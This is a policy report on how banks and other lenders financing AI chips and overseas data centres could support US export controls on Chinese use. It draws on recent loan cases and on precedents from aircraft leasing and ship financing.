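Some bankers worried about remote access before the rules required a license for it. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips*, a Bloomberg report on the market in January 2026, found that at least nine bankers at global lenders had privately expressed concern about deals that would give Chinese users access to advanced chips. In late 2025, a Western bank declined to finance a data center operator in Malaysia because of a link to China.

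PaleBlueDot AI, a Silicon Valley company, was also having trouble borrowing about $300 million to buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Tokyo, where they would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. JPMorgan had helped prepare marketing materials for other lenders, but after at least four months the deal had made little progress. Some of those involved said the bankers' concerns were one reason.

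The arrangement would generally have been legal at the time, so the bankers seem to have feared a political backlash more than a penalty under General Prohibition 10. That suggests lenders can be cautious about a chip's user even when no rule requires it. But nine anonymous bankers are a small sample, and lenders heard other similar pitches, which they may have funded.

These bankers also didn't have to discover who the user was, because PaleBlueDot needed to tell lenders about Xiaohongshu, the source of the Tokyo project's expected income. A borrower that expected trouble could instead present a Singaporean cloud company as its customer.

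PaleBlueDot later tried private credit. By September 2026 it was seeking about $600 million from investors including Brookfield for a site in South Korea, again to serve Xiaohongshu, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Those lenders are now asking whether the project needs a US license. Private credit funds may have fewer duties than banks to identify a borrower, but they too can lose money if the government blocks the chips.

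### Bridge Data Centres and Megaspeed

While PaleBlueDot was struggling to borrow $300 million, Bridge Data Centres already had a $2.8 billion loan, made in 2025, for a data center in Malaysia. Bridge is a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed $120.28 million, about 4 percent of the loan.

The Star reports that the data center's customers included the Chinese technology company ByteDance, which a Malaysian government agency had named in a press release. The data center also had service contracts with Megaspeed. Campbell, in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*, says the two banks overlooked a danger in the loan.

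Megaspeed was Bridge's customer, not the banks', and Megaspeed's own customers were one step further from the banks. The loan was for the data center, and Megaspeed imported its own GPUs, so the chips under suspicion were probably not the banks' collateral. A lender in this position may have no list of the chips' serial numbers and no contract with their owner.

Even a bank that had investigated Megaspeed might have found little. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. But in January 2026, The Star was still quoting an Nvidia spokesperson's statement that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion and that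 Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. A bank that relied on that statement would have been reassured about Megaspeed even though Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

Screening would not have revealed the inquiry either, because opening an investigation does not put a company on the Entity List. The banks would have needed a private warning from Commerce or Nvidia. BIS can give such warnings, but only after a bank reports suspicious activity.

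The Megaspeed inquiry was still open in late 2026. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report on why Commerce stopped, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. According to the joint statement of November 16, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. The December 8 indictment in the Supermicro case does not charge the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

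Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, another cloud provider (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). There is no suggestion that Zenlayer has done anything wrong. But a cloud provider has customers of its own, so the banks are still two steps away from whoever uses the computers.

### An export clause in the next loan

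Bridge now wants to borrow more. The Business Times' *Bain's Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* (2026) reported in October that Bridge had raised its target from $5 billion to $6.6 billion. This time, JPMorgan and Citigroup have proposed terms that make Bridge responsible for following US export controls and the Entity List rules. Dina, citing Bloomberg, writes that a breach could let the banks declare a default, though the wording may still change.

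CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement had no export-control terms this specific, so the clause is good evidence that banks will write such terms when they are worried enough. The clause gives the banks a remedy if they learn of a breach. To learn of one, they would also need a right to information about Megaspeed's successor and its customers, which the reported terms do not mention.

The clause may also remain an American practice. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, and that US banks had more to lose. General Prohibition 10 covers foreign lenders too, but US lenders face an additional rule, under which BIS bars Americans from supporting certain weapons and military intelligence activities and counts financing as support.

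### Lenders after the November 2026 rule

The remote access rule gave lenders a stronger reason to ask about users. Before November 19, a Chinese company's remote use of bank-financed chips usually involved no violation. Now, if a data center provides enough computing power to such a company without a required license, a lender that knows this and keeps financing the chips could break General Prohibition 10.

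Banks reacted quickly. Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank have been asking ZanKore, the Indonesian company with a $3.1 billion loan, whether it can legally receive the chips and sell access to them. AsiaOne reports that ZanKore has not drawn any of the money. Three of the four banks are from outside the United States, and they were asking about export rules within weeks of Dina's report that such lenders had not changed their terms.

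*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though none had reportedly been canceled. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore quoted by AsiaOne, said lenders may demand proof of a license before a borrower can draw money for chips. He added that data center operators may ask customers to identify who will use the computers and require them to report later changes in use or ownership.

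However, lenders will find the rule hard to apply. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The 2,000 chips in the Malaysian example are well above it.

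The threshold applies to a whole data center, or to several that work together as one. Suppose two neoclouds in the same building each rent 500 H100s to a different Chinese company. The building's total appears to exceed the threshold, but each neocloud's lender sees only 500 chips. The building's operator is better placed to add up the total.

A lender also needs to know what the customer uses the chips for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. PaleBlueDot might not need a license under this control if Xiaohongshu used the Korean chips only to recommend posts, but might need one if Xiaohongshu also trained a large language model on them. Xiaohongshu may promise one use in its contract, but a lender can't confirm that use by checking the company's name and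 owners.

### Customer checks for cloud providers

A cloud provider is closer to the user than a lender is, and the government has tried more than one way to make providers check:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's cloud identity proposal | Would make US cloud providers verify foreign customers, and make their foreign resellers do the same | Proposed in January 2024, unfinished when the Biden administration ended |
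| Remote Access Security Act | Would let Commerce control remote access directly | Passed by the House in January 2026, but also needs the Senate |
| November 2026 rule | Makes overseas data centers check customers' ownership and obtain licenses for significant Chinese use | In force, with public comments due by January 19, 2027 |

Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* describes the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act as overwhelming. But in December 2026, the November rule was the measure that clearly bound data centers. Data centers already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS says those that do not may face restrictions on future chip exports.

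The November rule applies only when a chip is exported, or changes hands or uses in a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The 2024 proposal would have done more in that case, because it concerned American cloud providers' foreign customers wherever the servers were. Until a similar rule becomes law, a lender's file may be one of the few places outside the cloud company where such a customer's name appears. The rental could be legal, so the lender would often have nothing to report.

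For data centers abroad, lenders could help most by tracking changes after the chips arrive. A seller checks a neocloud once, before shipment, but the neocloud may sign a new customer two years later. The November rule requires the owner or operator to get a license if the new customer brings the data center's Chinese use above the threshold. A lender could ask for an updated customer list every quarter, with each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and refuse to lend more until the borrower showed any license it needed.

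Banks also see who pays, because in many chip loans the customer's rent goes into an account that the lenders control. If the contract names a company in Singapore but the money comes from Hangzhou, the bank should ask why. BIS's 2024 guidance lists a related warning sign, a last-minute change in which a payment due from a country of concern comes from another country or company instead. A cloud provider's identity check could miss these signs if it looked only at the name on the contract. To see them, a private credit fund would need the bank that holds the account to share the payment records.

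This check would catch a careless intermediary. But if the Singapore company collected money from the developer in Hangzhou and paid the neocloud from its own account, the lender would see an ordinary payment from the customer it expected.

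## Whether creditors want what governments want

A lender has little financial reason to ask where the chips are as long as the borrower pays in full and on time. An export-control agency still has reason to ask, because a chip in the wrong country is a problem even if the loan is being repaid. Their interests align only when a missing chip or a forbidden user would cost the lender money.

| What happens | For the lender | For the government |
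|---|---|---|
| Thieves take servers from a truck | A loss, unless the insurer pays | The chips may reach a forbidden user |
| The borrower ships servers to China and stops paying | A loss, with little left to seize | A violation |
| The borrower sells servers in China and repays early | Its money back, minus some future interest | A violation |
| The borrower rents chips to a forbidden user and pays on time | Steady income, unless officials step in | A violation |
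| An honest borrower goes bankrupt | Probably a loss | No problem, if the chips stay put |

If a borrower goes bankrupt, the lender can become a smuggling risk. It would want to sell the seized servers for as much as possible, and chips can resell in China for up to twice their original price. A bank is unlikely to sell to a smuggler knowingly, but it might not ask many questions of a broker who made an unusually good offer.

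A lender's interest in the hardware also shrinks as the borrower repays. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave's August 2026 loan covers 70 percent of the cost of the GPUs, and that CoreWeave will repay it over about four and a half years. CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six years. Suppose a borrower on similar terms buys $100 million of GPUs and repays the $70 million loan in equal installments. After three years it owes about $23 million, and the GPUs have a book value of $50 million. More than half of the GPUs could disappear before the book value of the rest fell below the debt, although the lender might notice sooner if the rent fell.

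### When silence pays

Suppose a borrower owes $400 million and the lender discovers that some of the borrower's servers have gone to China. If the lender tells the export agency, officials may shut the borrower down. The lender would then sell the remaining servers for $240 million and lose $160 million. If the lender doesn't tell the agency, it can charge the borrower a fee for waiving the breach of the loan agreement and keep collecting payments.

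Officials might have a 20 percent chance of finding out anyway, and the lender would then lose the $160 million and pay a penalty. Even without counting the fee, staying silent costs the lender less on average unless the penalty is more than $640 million.

In practice, a lender that stays silent could also be breaking General Prohibition 10, and its employees could face prosecution. Few bankers would risk prison to protect a loan. A lender is more likely to waive a smaller breach without learning what caused it. For example, if an inspection report is three months late and the borrower offers a fee for more time, the lender may accept and never find out that the servers are gone.

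### The stalled loan to ZanKore

Lenders can care a great deal about export rules when their money depends on those rules. A recent example is the $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore, the Indonesian neocloud. *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that five banks had agreed to provide the money and that ZanKore hoped to reach one gigawatt of capacity within three years. By early December, the banks still had not finished selling the loan to other lenders.

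Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) put compliance with US curbs in its headline. The original Bloomberg report, as summarized by Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, gives three reasons for the delay:

- Nvidia had promised to buy computing capacity that ZanKore couldn't sell, but the two sides had not settled the terms to the lenders' satisfaction.
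- ZanKore had not approved the financial model that lenders' credit committees needed.
- Under the November 19 rule, the chips needed a US export license, so the lead banks had to get clearance from BIS through outside lawyers before they could resume work.

So the lenders had doubts about both the guarantee and the license. But the banks had already missed their October target when BIS filed the rule on November 16, so the license can't have caused the original delay. The unfinished guarantee and financial model are more likely causes, and the rule then made the delay longer.

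The lenders seem to have cared least about the end users. Faisal reports that ZanKore's customers are all in the United States, which had made the loan look safe from the controls on Chinese users. Besides asking about remote access, the lenders worried that the US might delay, deny or withdraw the license, according to AsiaOne. Any of these could leave ZanKore with a loan to repay and no chips to rent out.

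Other borrowers have faced more questions about users. *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported in late November that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three big banks were asking data center clients to disclose who ultimately uses their chips and to prove they complied with the new rule. One of those banks, OCBC, said most of its data center business served large American cloud companies and that it had found no major problems.

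Lenders have the most power before they pay out the loan. AsiaOne reports that they may lean toward canceling a loan like ZanKore's if the borrower can't get a license. At this stage, canceling costs a lender some fees. Once ZanKore has spent $3.1 billion on servers, the same lender would need the project to keep running and might hope that officials overlooked a violation.

Lenders also still want to finance data centers. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for them in 2026 up to December 2, 45 percent more than in 2025. A cautious bank may therefore lose a loan to a competitor, which gives it a reason to ask only the questions its lawyers insist on.

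### Does a guarantee make lenders indifferent?

Nvidia has offered a six-year contract to buy any computing capacity ZanKore can't sell, up to 100 megawatts. That would cover the whole first stage of the project, and the contract would run a year longer than ZanKore's loan. The lenders could stop worrying about the chips if Nvidia had instead promised to repay the loan whatever happened.

This kind of guarantee should give lenders a reason to keep the chips in place. If ZanKore shipped its servers to China, it would have no capacity to sell to Nvidia, and Nvidia would presumably owe nothing. The final terms could change this, for example if Nvidia agreed to pay even when the servers were not running.

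The guarantee would give lenders less reason to research the users. If Nvidia will pay for any capacity that a customer stops renting, Nvidia's credit rating matters more to lenders than the customer's does. Governments might therefore learn less about users from lenders.

Nvidia also offers some borrowers other support, including financial guarantees and promises about the resale value of used chips. A promise about resale value should keep lenders interested in where the chips are, since they would need the chips to collect on it. A direct guarantee of the debt is the worst kind of support for tracking, because the lender gets paid whether or not the chips are still there.

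A loan's guarantor could also require tracking. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) describes Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for a campus that OpenAI will use in Ohio. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the guarantee takes effect only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computers are under way. In return, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment. Nvidia could also refuse to guarantee a loan unless the borrower installed Fleet Intelligence and let both the lender and the Commerce Department see the results. It would have a financial reason to do this, because it would not want to pay for capacity that a borrower had secretly sold.

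### Russia's retention of leased aircraft

Even a creditor that wants its property back may be unable to get it. At the start of 2022, Russian airlines were leasing about 500 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, from foreign companies. Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention in 2011, so lessors could register their rights in the treaty's international registry and expect Russian courts to recognize them. Most of the aircraft were also on the national registers of Bermuda or Ireland, which Russia did not control.

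After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the European Union banned the leasing of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until March 28 to end existing contracts. For a few weeks, the lessors and their governments both wanted the aircraft out of Russia. Lessors canceled leases and seized some planes that had landed in other countries, and Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the planes on its register.

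Russia stopped lessors from repossessing their planes by restricting aircraft exports on March 10, 2022. Four days later it passed a law that let its airlines put foreign-owned planes on the Russian register, and the airlines kept flying them on domestic routes. Lessors lost control of around 400 aircraft. AerCap, the largest lessor, had 135 aircraft and 14 engines with Russian airlines when the war in Ukraine began, and recovered only 22 aircraft and three engines in the first months.

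The lessors then tried to recover their money from insurers. On June 11, 2025, Mr Justice Butcher of the High Court in London ruled in their favor in a case about 147 aircraft and 16 engines. He found that they had lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, when Russia restricted exports. Because a government had caused the loss, the war-risk insurers had to pay, rather than those that covered ordinary physical loss. AerCap's share was about $1.035 billion.

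AerCap had also received about $645 million from a Russian insurer in September 2023 to settle its claims over 17 aircraft and five engines leased to Aeroflot and a subsidiary. The aircraft stayed in Russia. That was a reasonable outcome for a company that wanted its money, but it didn't help the governments that wanted Russian airlines to have fewer planes.

Registration gave the lessors priority over rival creditors and a clear public record of which aircraft they had a claim on, but it could not make a Russian airport release a plane. A chip registry would have the same weakness if a host government decided to keep the chips. A data center is also harder to recover than an aircraft, because an aircraft may land in a friendlier country.

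The United States would then have to pressure the government rather than the borrower. The November 2026 rule provides for something similar on a smaller scale. BIS lists import restrictions and tighter controls on future chip exports among the possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion.

### India's 2025 law

India's dispute with aircraft lessors was over its bankruptcy law and was much easier to resolve. India joined the Cape Town Convention in 2008 but did not fully write it into domestic law. When the airline Go First filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, an Indian tribunal froze its assets, and lessors could not take back more than 50 aircraft. In April 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered the aviation regulator to remove 54 of them from the national register so that they could leave the country.

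A year later India passed the Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act, which took effect in May 2025. It lets the treaty override conflicting Indian law, including bankruptcy law. The government had good reason to help, because nervous lessors charge Indian airlines more.

A country that wanted to make chip loans cheaper could pass a similar law for servers. The law would help a lender remove collateral from a bankrupt neocloud, and perhaps from one that had broken a location covenant. But a lender would have little reason to use this power while the borrower was still paying.

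### Advice to ship financiers

Governments have already asked creditors to help track movable property. Large ships on international voyages carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity and position. Crews that smuggle oil often switch it off. In May 2020 the US State Department, Treasury and Coast Guard published an advisory about this and other ways of evading sanctions. They addressed it to much of the shipping industry, including banks that finance ships, and encouraged recipients to respond when clients' ships stopped transmitting.

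Ship lending is a close precedent for asking chip lenders to respond when a server stops reporting its location. Monitoring would be easier for ships, because a bank can buy tracking data from a commercial service without the borrower's help. Crews sometimes have honest reasons to stop reporting a ship's location, such as avoiding pirates, so a lender has to ask for an explanation before it calls a default. A chip lender would have to do the same, because a server may stop reporting when its GPUs break.

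The evidence that the advice worked is weak. In 2021 the shipping association BIMCO published a standard clause on switched-off AIS for contracts between shipowners and the companies that hire their ships. This shows the industry took the problem seriously, but the clause was not a loan term, and its publication does not show how many ships kept transmitting.

Meanwhile, after 2022, hundreds of old tankers joined a "shadow fleet" that evades sanctions to carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil, often with AIS switched off or sending false positions. New sanctions on Russia caused most of this growth, so it doesn't prove that the advice failed. The advice may well have improved the behavior of shipowners with bank loans. But many of the shadow fleet's owners bought old ships cheaply through obscure companies and, like chip smugglers who pay cash, had little need for a Western bank.

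### Putting the covenant in the export license

A government could go further than advice and make a location covenant a condition of the export license. Licenses already contain conditions about how buyers behave. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on certain chip exports to China requires the company receiving the chips to check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized remote access. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers.

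A condition of this kind would be well timed for ZanKore because its lenders are already waiting for the license. They would read the conditions before releasing any money, and BIS would not have to persuade each bank separately. The main drafting problem is that a lender can normally waive its own covenant, so the license would have to require BIS's consent to any waiver, or at least prompt notice of one.

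The license should also place the same duty directly on the chips' owner, so that the duty covers cash buyers and outlasts the loan. The lender's covenant would then be a backup, useful mainly because a lender can cut off funding faster than an agency can finish an investigation.

Licenses would still leave many chips uncovered. The November requirement excludes many US-headquartered buyers, although Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter has to report those transactions. Chips that arrived before the rule are also harder to cover, unless their owner wants to buy more.

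### Conditions from public lenders

The government can set terms more easily when it is one of the lenders. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from private banks. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to use federal loans and guarantees to promote exports of American AI systems, so EXIM may finance more chips in future. EXIM could require borrowers to report the chips' serial numbers and accept surprise inspections. Private banks that wanted its guarantee would then have to include those terms in their own contracts.

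EXIM already does something similar for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It can finance some of these if the buyer will use them mainly for civilian purposes, and the buyer must report how it uses them. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that some of the required documents had arrived late or not at all, and recommended that EXIM set out what staff should do when this happens. So even a public lender with a clear duty to monitor use can neglect that duty, probably because its staff spend most of their time making loans and getting them repaid.

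If EXIM unconditionally guaranteed most of a loan, the private bank would have less reason to monitor the chips. EXIM could refuse to pay a bank that had ignored missing servers, but banks would probably charge more for loans if they could lose the guarantee.

### Protecting a lender that reports

A lender will be more willing to report a borrower if it loses less money by doing so. In the example of the $400 million debt, the lender lost $160 million because officials shut down the data center. Suppose the government instead let a lender that reported promptly transfer the remaining servers, still running, to another licensed operator, cutting the lender's loss to $40 million. With the same 20 percent chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter silence would fall from $640 million to $40 million.

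Federal forfeiture law already contains a version of this idea. When the government seizes property connected with a crime, someone with a recorded security interest can often keep that interest as an "innocent owner". A lender that learned of the crime must show that it did what it reasonably could to stop it, and giving the police timely notice can help show this. The protection does not cover every kind of export seizure, so a lender might not know in advance whether it applied. Congress could remove that doubt by extending the protection to lenders that report diverted chips.

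Lenders might become careless if reporting always protected their money. The government could limit the protection to lenders that had carried out the inspections their contracts allowed. It could also deny protection to lenders that reported only after the borrower stopped paying, since by then they would have had their own reasons to look for the chips.
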